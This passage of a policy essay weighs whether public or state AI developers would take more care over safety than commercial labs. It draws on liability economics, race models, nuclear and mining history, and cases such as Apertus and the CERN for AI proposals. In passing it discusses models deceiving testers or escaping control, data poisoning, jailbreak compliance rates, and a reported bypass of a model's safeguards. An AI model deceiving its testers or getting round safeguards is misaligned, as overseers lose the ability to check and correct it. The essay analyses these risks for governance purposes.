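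That advantage also depends on the size of the state's economy. If harm fell on countries in proportion to their income, a 20% share would be roughly right for the United States or China. The UAE has about 0.5% of the world economy, so its expected loss from the $100 billion disaster would be $5 million, a tenth of the company's. A small, rich state that publishes a model for the whole world can therefore have less reason for caution than a company, unless other countries can make it pay for the harm.

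Shavell also considers how much care people take once they have decided to do something risky. Suppose an extra test costs $0.04 billion and halves the chance of disaster. The test would reduce the company's expected loss by only $0.025 billion, so the company skips it. It would reduce the state's expected loss by $0.1 billion, so the state runs it. But if testing made the state miss a summit where it planned to launch the model, and so lose prestige it values at $0.07 billion, the state would skip the test too.

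Liability law can change the company's choice. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. If courts regarded the test as part of reasonable care, the company would run it, because spending $0.04 billion would remove its whole expected loss of $0.05 billion. Shavell therefore considers the problem less severe under a negligence rule. However, courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for AI.

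Shavell discusses several other remedies. Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for the full expected harm through its premiums, but the company might take even less care if the insurer could not see how careful it was. Lawmakers can also make a company's owners liable, which would matter for HUMAIN because Aramco and PIF are far richer than it is. Direct safety rules work whatever a developer's wealth, provided the regulator knows which precautions to require. All of these remedies are harder to apply when the government that enforces the law also owns the developer.

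### Officials and their careers

The officials who make a state's decisions bear much less of the harm than the state does. Suppose an official approves a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster and gets credit when it launches. If a disaster has a one-in-four chance of happening while the official is still in office, and investigators have a one-in-two chance of tracing it to the approval, the official has about a 1-in-800 chance of losing the job. Officials are therefore judgment-proof in a sense, because that chance is the same for a $100 billion disaster as for a $10 trillion one.

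A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades is more likely to still be in office when the harm arrives, but is also harder to remove over that harm. Elections do not reliably solve the problem either, because most voters can get cheap electricity from a distant reactor while the people who live near it bear most of the danger.

Personal incentives can also make officials too cautious. A safety reviewer who gets no credit for a launch and all the blame for an accident has a reason to block even worthwhile releases. How cautious an official is likely to be therefore depends largely on whether their job is to launch models or to check them.

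### Rivalry between states

The release rule leaves out competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is low, teams can gain a lot by reducing safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team hates to lose. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

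Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n because every team is equally likely to win. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

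s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, having more teams or greater enmity makes a disaster more likely. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
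| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These figures show how a state developer could make a race more dangerous even if it needs no revenue, though they are not forecasts. A government that sees a rival's victory as a threat to the nation has a higher e than an investor who would only lose money from that victory.

The table also suggests that public rankings could increase risk by showing teams how close they are. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that teams may cut corners if they discover they are close, but may compete less if they discover they are far apart. State developers were well behind the leaders in late 2026, so a ranking gives them little reason to take risks to try to overtake OpenAI, though it could still encourage them to race one another.

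*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies that each bear only part of the danger they create. In an illustrative scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule on research that applied to all three labs would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. If only one lab slowed down, much of the benefit would disappear.

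In Gan's model, the prize for arriving first doesn't include customer revenue, yet it is enough to make labs hurry. A state that wanted the prize could race just as fast, and each additional lab makes the others race harder. If all the labs published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep if they coordinated. TII and MBZUAI publish a good deal, but this does little to slow the leading labs as long as those labs keep their own discoveries private.

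*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race if they fear a rival will act first, however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a state that holds back would lose prestige but still face much of the danger, so p × H has little influence on its decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. This warning about governments is speculative, but commercial labs have already cited competitors when weakening their pledges to pause.

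### Pollution by public and private facilities

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public and private owners doing the same work under American environmental law. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

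Konisky and Teodoro controlled for facilities' size, earlier violations, location and local economic conditions. The table compares public facilities with similar private ones.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
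| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| A financial penalty for a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these percentage differences are small in absolute terms. The gap in health violations is 0.02 per utility per year, or one extra violation every 50 years. For monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water on time or report the results, the gap is about one every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

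Their explanation is political. A company can often pass the cost of obeying a rule to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay. A public agency also has less to fear from breaking the rule, because a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supplier, and the agency may have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of environmental rulings over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through new legislation.

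Some of the gap could arise because public agencies take on difficult jobs that companies avoid. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) says privatisation is "not the only solution" and suggests stronger incentives and more help for public agencies. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, add that managers of wastewater plants may respond to pressures other than money.

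The finding about monitoring is the most relevant to AI, because AI safety laws consist largely of duties to test and report. It gives some reason to expect state developers to neglect those duties more often than private companies do. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, since a late water sample and a disastrous release have very different causes.

### What happened when American reactors entered the market

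Around 2000, American utilities sold about half the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Most of the sellers were already private, so the sales were mostly not privatisations. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) points out that the term "public utility" describes the service a company provides, not who owns it. The sales did expose the reactors to the market. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices and lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped.

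When utilities sold some of their nuclear reactors, many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at those the utilities kept. This comparison filters out the effect of improvements common to all reactors.

| Measure | Change at sold reactors, relative to the others |
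|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction | Fell |
| Fires | Fell |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | Fell |
| Workers' exposure to radiation | Fell |
| Electricity generated | Rose by 10 percentage points |

The last row comes from an earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram. The increase came to more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The reactors produced more without an apparent loss of safety, although the safety estimates are imprecise because accidents are rare. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance because a safety incident could shut a profitable reactor for months.

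Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of malfunctions in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, after correcting what they considered problems with its data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that market exposure did not make reactors more dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them safer.

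Neither result measures the chance of a meltdown, the most important risk. Hausman also thinks the improvement depended on a strict regulator that could shut an unsafe reactor. Without such a regulator, an owner could save money on repairs and keep selling electricity. An owner who expected a reactor to close soon might also skip repairs, because there would be little future income to protect.

The effect of markets also seems to vary by country. Benson studied the reliability of reactors in 38 countries, recording separately who owned them, whether their owners also ran the grid and whether they sold into a competitive market. Opening markets coincided with large improvements in the United States and Canada, but with small ones or none elsewhere. Performance can also improve without a change of ownership. Benson cites research on Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate state-owned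 companies, where unplanned stoppages then fell by 25%.

The reactor evidence supports market discipline mainly for faults that cost the developer sales, because a reactor stops earning money when it malfunctions. Even for those faults, a regulator probably contributed to the effect. The evidence is less applicable to faults that don't interrupt revenue, such as an AI model helping a fraudster.

### Death rates in Chinese coal mines

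In Chinese coal mining, by contrast, state-owned mines seem to have been safer. In the mid-2000s, large state-owned mines had about one death for every million tonnes of coal, while township and village mines had more than five. By the official count, about 6,000 miners died each year, most of them in the smaller mines.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of ownership. Many township mines belonged to local collectives, though private contractors often ran them. State mines were also larger and had more machinery, better ventilation and more engineers, and the central government helped pay for their safety equipment. A private company with the same equipment might have done as well.

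Counting deaths per tonne also favours mines with more machines, because each miner produces more. Suppose a miner produces 500 tonnes a year in a state mine and 100 in a township mine. Producing a million tonnes a year then takes 2,000 miners in the state mine and 10,000 in the township mine. If one state miner and five township miners die that year, the township mine has five times as many deaths per tonne, but miners in both have the same 1 in 2,000 risk of dying. Actual output per miner varied from mine to mine, but the official rate does not measure each miner's risk.

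An explosion at the state-owned Sunjiawan mine killed 214 people in February 2005. Small mines accounted for most mining deaths at the time, but each had far fewer workers underground at once. An owner can therefore have a better average safety record and still run the sites where the largest disasters happen.

Despite these problems, the mines offer some support for insulation from competition. Officials repeatedly closed small mines, so their owners had reason to dig quickly and little reason to buy ventilation that would take years to pay off. Hausman describes the same danger for a reactor near closure. A state mine that expected to operate for decades could invest in safety. Similarly, an AI developer with secure funding could build testing facilities that would not be useful for several years.

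Government supervision of the mines also mattered. Some local officials held shares in mines they were supposed to inspect, and in 2005 the central government ordered officials to give up such investments. A private mine could escape inspection as easily as a state-owned one if an official secretly held shares in it.

### Why the United States split its Atomic Energy Commission

For nearly thirty years, the US Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and, once private reactors were allowed, regulated their safety. By the early 1970s, critics thought its enthusiasm for reactors was weakening its judgement as a regulator. At hearings that began in 1972, some experts from the commission or its laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as promised, and critics accused the commission of playing down those doubts.

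In 1974, Congress separated the development of nuclear power from its regulation. According to *Can Nuclear Power Compete* (Rothwell, 1992), one new agency took over development and later became part of the Department of Energy, while another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the safety regulator for civilian reactors. The split freed the regulator's staff from responsibility for developing nuclear power, but it did not guarantee that they could regulate it well. Rothwell describes how a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, overwhelmed them.

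The split also left most government weapons sites outside the new regulator's control. DOE ran these sites through contractors and largely judged their safety itself. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

The year before the raid, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside reviewer. Its experts can inspect DOE's defence nuclear sites and see classified information. The board cannot fine contractors or close buildings, but it can publish recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. This gives Congress and nearby residents an independent opinion about sites that journalists cannot enter, and makes it harder for DOE to ignore a warning quietly.

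The board's influence depends on its access to information. In 2018 DOE issued an order that limited what its staff and contractors could share with the board, and Congress responded the next year by strengthening the board's legal right to information. State fines can also help. In 1992, after the Supreme Court restricted states' power to fine federal sites, Congress let states fine those sites for hazardous-waste violations.

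When the officials who promote a national AI model also decide whether it is safe, the state developer has the same conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove in 1974. Giving those jobs to separate agencies would help in Saudi Arabia or South Korea as it did in the United States, though a safety agency under the same ruler as the developer would be less independent than one that answers to an elected legislature. An outside board with access to secret test results could also review AI work at the national laboratories without publishing dangerous details.

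AI reviewers would often have less time to act. A nuclear site stays in place, so the safety board can keep inspecting it and pressing for repairs. Reviewers of an open-weight model have to act before its release, when officials with a launch date to meet are least likely to welcome a review.

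## The case for public developers that put safety first

Separating a national AI developer from its safety reviewers would remove one conflict of interest. Some researchers and politicians want to go further and create public developers whose main purpose is safety. Their argument has five steps.

1. A commercial lab earns nothing from a new model until it releases it, and rivals can take its customers while it tests.
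2. So the lab has reasons to shorten its tests, keep bad results private and put its researchers on work that improves products.
3. A public developer's budget does not depend on sales.
4. So it can delay a release, publish bad results and study a danger for years without producing anything to sell.
5. So a government that wanted a developer to put safety first could create one.

Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month. Three more months of testing would cost a commercial lab $1.5 billion in lost sales plus the cost of the tests, while a public developer would pay only for the tests.

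Step 2 has good support, since several leading labs have weakened their pledges to pause and some cited competitors. But a developer that doesn't depend on sales can still face deadlines, as HUMAIN's early launch of humain-m3 showed. Step 5 also covers only what a government could do if it wanted to.

### Who wants such a developer

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a publicly funded project would have different incentives from a company. Such a project might also make safety cheaper. If protecting a model from theft costs $1 billion, ten labs would spend $10 billion between them, and a thief would need to break into only one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found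 that companies may be unable to protect their models from theft by well-resourced states without government help.

People use the label "CERN for AI" for very different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 forum essay, cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects, ranging from an institute that tests companies' models to a joint effort to build frontier ones. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that would suit companies and governments (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

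European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European version in July 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024). The think tank's later plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. Some of its programme directors would fund outside teams, while in-house staff would do the work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. Its members would be European countries and close partners such as Canada.

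This plan only partly fits the five-step argument. The institution would get most of its money from governments, but some would come from industry, technology licences and renting out computers, so it would have customers to please. It is also supposed to improve Europe's competitiveness and cybersecurity. A director with all these goals could find good reasons to release a model early.

The Public AI Network, a group that promotes publicly run AI, cares more about access than about safety. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) calls on governments to pay for running and improving open models as well as training them, and to make institutions answerable to the public for the results. Supporters of public options have similar aims. According to Sitaraman and Parek, they expect public AI to serve needs that companies neglect and to give dominant companies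 some competition. Safety could be one of those needs, but it is rarely the main one.

*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* comes closer to the argument. It proposes AI Sentinel, a British national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and serve as the "brain" of a regulator. The laboratory could succeed without launching a popular model.

### LawZero, a non-profit route

A safety-first developer can be a non-profit rather than a government body. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. It is working on "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. The system could serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

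LawZero has no customers and no minister setting a launch date, so it avoids two of the pressures that make developers hurry. But it has much less money than OpenAI, which expected to use up $30 million about every six hours in 2026. Bengio has said that a guardrail needs to be at least as capable as the agent it watches, and that donors, governments or labs would have to pay for a version that large. OpenAI also began as a non-profit, and it created a commercial arm in 2019 because it needed more capital than donors would give. If LawZero's method works, public money could let it grow without a commercial arm.

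### Apertus, Switzerland's public model

Apertus is one of the best tests of the argument. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

EPFL's *Apertus* lists more than 10 million hours of chip time from CSCS, money from the board that oversees the federal universities, and contributions from partners such as the phone company Swisscom. At an assumed $2 an hour, the chip time would be worth about $20 million, slightly more than the estimated cost of training Falcon 180B.

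The Apertus team was unusually strict about its training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Many websites use a file to tell AI companies' software not to collect their pages. The team followed those instructions as they stood in January 2025, even when using copies of the pages that others had made years earlier. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

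To stop the models from reciting their training data, the team used a method called the Goldfish objective. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict every token in a passage. The Goldfish objective skips some tokens, so the model never learns the exact passage and has to guess the missing ones. The method largely prevented word-for-word copying, even of passages the model had seen 128 times, without noticeably reducing the model's abilities.

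The team released the weights, the code, versions of the model saved during training, and instructions for rebuilding the training data. Few companies would publish so much, partly because it would give copyright holders evidence to use in court. The release therefore gives Step 4 some support, but only on disclosure.

### How well Apertus works, and who uses it

Apertus is much weaker than the leading commercial models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimates that it was already about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The 70-billion-parameter version also trails open-weight models of similar size in programming, maths and reasoning.

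Some organisations still prefer Apertus. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents, and the canton's migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. A Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. AI Singapore chose it as the basis for a Southeast Asian model because its researchers wanted to know exactly what was in the training data. Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments, which is probably a better measure of its use.

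Liip, a Zurich agency, tested Apertus for answering residents' questions about the city and decided not to use it for clients because its answers too often went beyond the sources it had been given. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, was better at following instructions and at declining to answer when it lacked information, but it still didn't keep to its sources well enough.

CSCS (2026) describes the new version of Apertus as a response to feedback on the first one, so users who don't pay have some influence. In September the team also arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This is an easy substitute for customer feedback, though Apertus still loses no income when Liip chooses another model.

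### Openness without much severe-risk testing

The Apertus team chose not to try to make its models resist jailbreaks. Users can train the safeguards out of an open model, so the team left protection to whoever builds a product with Apertus. The table shows results from Hernández-Cano and colleagues on how often several models complied with harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | All requests | Direct requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
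|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9% | 10.3% | 36.2% |
| EuroLLM 22B (European public project) | 8.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi state) | 7.0% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.8% | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 10.6% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

Apertus did somewhat better than Meta's model and much worse than Alibaba's, so its public funding did not make it stand out. EuroLLM and ALLaM show that an open model from a public developer can refuse far more often. Even removable refusals would stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them. The Apertus team worried, as commercial labs do, that too many refusals would make the model less useful.

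Like K2 Think's safety tests, HarmBench does not measure how dangerous a model's help would be. For the gravest dangers, the team tried prompts by hand, covering chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, medical disinformation, and propaganda in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified delaying the release. These tests were brief, and the people who ran them belonged to the project that was releasing the model.

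EU law did not require more testing, because training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of the threshold for severe-risk duties. A model two years behind the leaders may also have needed less testing. Even so, the project is evidence that public developers are open and respect the law, but not that they are willing to wait or to spend heavily on severe risks.

*Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative's download page for its smaller new model, listed a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but left the results for a later technical report. People could therefore download the model before they could read how it did on the test. A commercial lab that did the same would rightly attract criticism.

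The project's team added artificial passages to the training data so that researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to make a model misbehave. The data and the saved versions of the model are public, so researchers elsewhere can trace when the model learned each passage. A company might not have made this contribution to safety research. It is close to the patient research in step 4, though it is only a small part of the project.

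### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a larger collaboration that has produced less so far. It brings together 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to build fully open models for European languages. The three-year project began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, just over half of it from the EU. It has since received more than 10 million hours of chip time on four public supercomputers.

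By early 2026, OpenEuroLLM had mostly released small models for comparing training methods. Tan and colleagues call their quality "unremarkable" by the standards of Qwen or DeepSeek, even though one of them receives OpenEuroLLM funding. They also explain that Europe had spread its public computing power across many separate language projects, so none had enough to train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM partly corrects this, but the CERN for AI plan would cost more than 800 times as much.

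Like Apertus, OpenEuroLLM emphasises languages, openness and compliance with European law. These aims are worthwhile and easy to check. Neither project was set up mainly to find out whether advanced AI can deceive its testers or escape control, so their record cannot show how well a public developer would do that work.

### If public models lag, do they matter?

The essay that calls a CERN for AI a distraction predicts that any politically realistic version would be a new lab two or three generations behind the leading developers. It would not slow them down, and its safety research might not apply to their models. For example, a method that catches a weak model lying could fail on a model that lies much better.

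More money would help, but perhaps not enough. The CERN for AI plan would spend €10 billion to €12 billion a year, about a quarter of the cash OpenAI expected to use up in 2026. Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek's success with relatively few resources as a sign that newcomers can catch up. But DeepSeek worked quickly under one founder, which a project with dozens of member governments would probably find hard to copy.

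Many public services do not need a frontier model. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe building an alternative to the Portuguese government's chatbot, which a large technology company supplies. Their version used small open models on local hardware with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. They tested it on 292 questions, half of them longer rewordings of the other half, and report performance similar to the commercial system's. The team wrote the questions to test its own product, so an outside test would be more convincing. If the result holds, a government can get a useful model without competing to build a frontier one.

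Developers have also used public computers to build widely used tools. The non-profit LAION used them to train an audio model that had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as one of Meta's most popular Llama models. A public developer could reach commercial labs in the same way by publishing a better safety test or a cheaper way to monitor agents, even if its own chatbot was poor.

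A public laboratory would need access to the strongest models to study dangers that appear only in them. It could test commercial labs' models under agreements or laws, as some American national laboratories already do, which costs far less than training its own. This favours something like AI Sentinel over a European rival to OpenAI.

### Governments that want something else

A government may care more about control or military power than about safety. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could bear the loss of revenue because it had other customers. If the department had owned the developer, the staff could have objected or resigned, but no separate organisation could have refused.

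Supporters can reply that governments know how to restrict themselves. The treaty that created the original CERN keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results, and physicists from rival countries have worked there for decades. However, advanced AI has many more direct military uses than particle physics, so member states would find it harder to keep a promise to avoid military work if they had a model that could break into an enemy's networks.

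Elections are another danger, as the cuts to British computing projects showed. CERN's members pay regular contributions under a treaty, which makes it harder for one new government to end the project. The drawback of this protection is that the people running a project that nobody can cancel have little reason to admit failure.

A state project could also intensify a race, because governments may hate losing to a rival even more than companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises a plan by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University to address this by centralising frontier training in one international project and creating an agency to monitor everyone else. Only countries that agreed to verifiable safety rules could import large numbers of chips. If both parts worked, the project would have no competitors. Belfield's later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation,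 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), includes a partnership of American allies and companies. This seems more achievable, but China could easily see the partnership as a competitor.

The critic of a CERN for AI would support merging the leading labs if they also paused, but doubts that their chief executives would ever agree. The critic prefers a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of AI, followed by an inspectorate. This plan is persuasive if the main problem is making developers follow rules. But if nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, inspectors would have little to enforce except a ban, and somebody would still have to do the safety research.

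### The 2026 debate on nationalising AI labs

Governments might also take control of labs that already exist. The clash between Anthropic and the Department of War brought this idea into public debate, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The article considers a sudden American takeover unlikely and expects control to grow in three stages:

| Stage | What the government gains |
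|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports and information about large computing clusters |
| Conditional permission | A say over risky training runs, releases and users |
| Operational integration | Secret projects, priority access to computers and labs that depend on defence contracts |

The United States has reached parts of the first stage. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for labs to give officials access to new models for 30 days before release, without requiring a licence. President Trump has also shown interest in buying public stakes in leading labs. The Cairo Review expects Washington to go further if a model becomes clearly dangerous, a major training run surprises officials, the military comes to depend on the technology, or China makes a breakthrough.

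The brief suspension of Claude Fable 5 that month showed how unprepared officials were. The government believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Companies and agencies had no established procedure for deciding who was right, so they improvised.

China has less need to nationalise, since it can already steer companies through registration rules, contracts and access to computers. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make its labs successful. The state may therefore gain control over releases in both countries without owning the developer. That control would make AI safer only if officials used it for safety, but most of the likely reasons for a takeover concern security and rivalry.

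### Bostrom's alternative of worldwide private ownership

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the "open global investment" model as a way to share control of AGI without a public developer. Private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. Each company's home government would regulate it, and stronger international guarantees would protect foreign shareholders from having their stakes seized.

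This approach could start with existing companies and laws, and governments would not have to pay for a giant laboratory. Those that wanted a share of the profits could invest through a pension or sovereign wealth fund. Bostrom also sees a possible double check, because a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and its government, while a government-run project would need only the government's.

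Foreign ownership might also reduce the enmity that leads teams to cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If a country owned 10% of a rival lab, it would lose less by coming second. But shares bring money more reliably than control, and investment gains would do little to reassure a government worried about its military strength.

Bostrom's model leaves the pressure to earn revenue in place. Shareholders in Cairo or Jakarta may want an early release as much as those in New York do. The home government would therefore have to restrain profitable but dangerous work, and the stricter it was, the less the labs and their investors would like the arrangement. The double check by company and government also fails when both want to hurry.

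### What a safety-first developer would need

The argument for a public developer holds only if the organisation's rules require it to put safety first, rather than merely allow it to. Four conditions matter most, and neither Apertus nor the CERN for AI plan fully meets them.

| Condition | Apertus | CERN for AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal safety mandate | None specific to severe risks; a charter guides the model's answers | Trustworthy AI, alongside competitiveness and security |
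| Multi-year funding | Public support, with a new version planned for 2027 | Estimated for three years |
| Independent evaluators | The team ran its own tests; outsiders can inspect the data and code | Two independent expert boards |
| Power to refuse release | With the team | Ultimately with member governments |

A legal mandate would put safety ahead of launch dates, national prestige and military use. A minister can change a mission statement quickly, but changing a law usually takes a public vote in the legislature. The mandate also has to name severe risks, because otherwise the developer can satisfy it with clean data and careful paperwork, which are easier to provide.

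Funding should last longer than one parliament and should not depend on rankings or licence income. Five years would give a team time to investigate how models deceive their testers. To maintain spending discipline, outside scientists could review the work at fixed dates and recommend closing projects from which researchers were no longer learning anything. The reviewers would have to count a well-run study as a success even if it found nothing.

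Evaluators need their own budget, access to the finished model and the right to publish. Tan and colleagues suggest making access for auditors a condition of public funding. They cite a four-level scale on which most current audits of private labs are at the lowest level, where auditors have limited access and little ability to check which model they are testing. Audits at the highest level would be thorough enough to support an international treaty. A public developer has fewer trade secrets to protect, so it could reasonably start near the top.

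The power to block a release must belong to someone who gains nothing from it. The expert boards in the CERN for AI plan can warn the public, but member governments keep control and may already have promised the model to their voters. A stronger version would let the evaluators block a release until the developer fixed the problems they found, and require ministers who overruled them to explain why to their parliaments.

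Switzerland could put safety first with Apertus 2.0 at little expense. Before release, it could give an outside team the finished weights for three months, let the team publish its findings, and agree in advance which results would stop the release.
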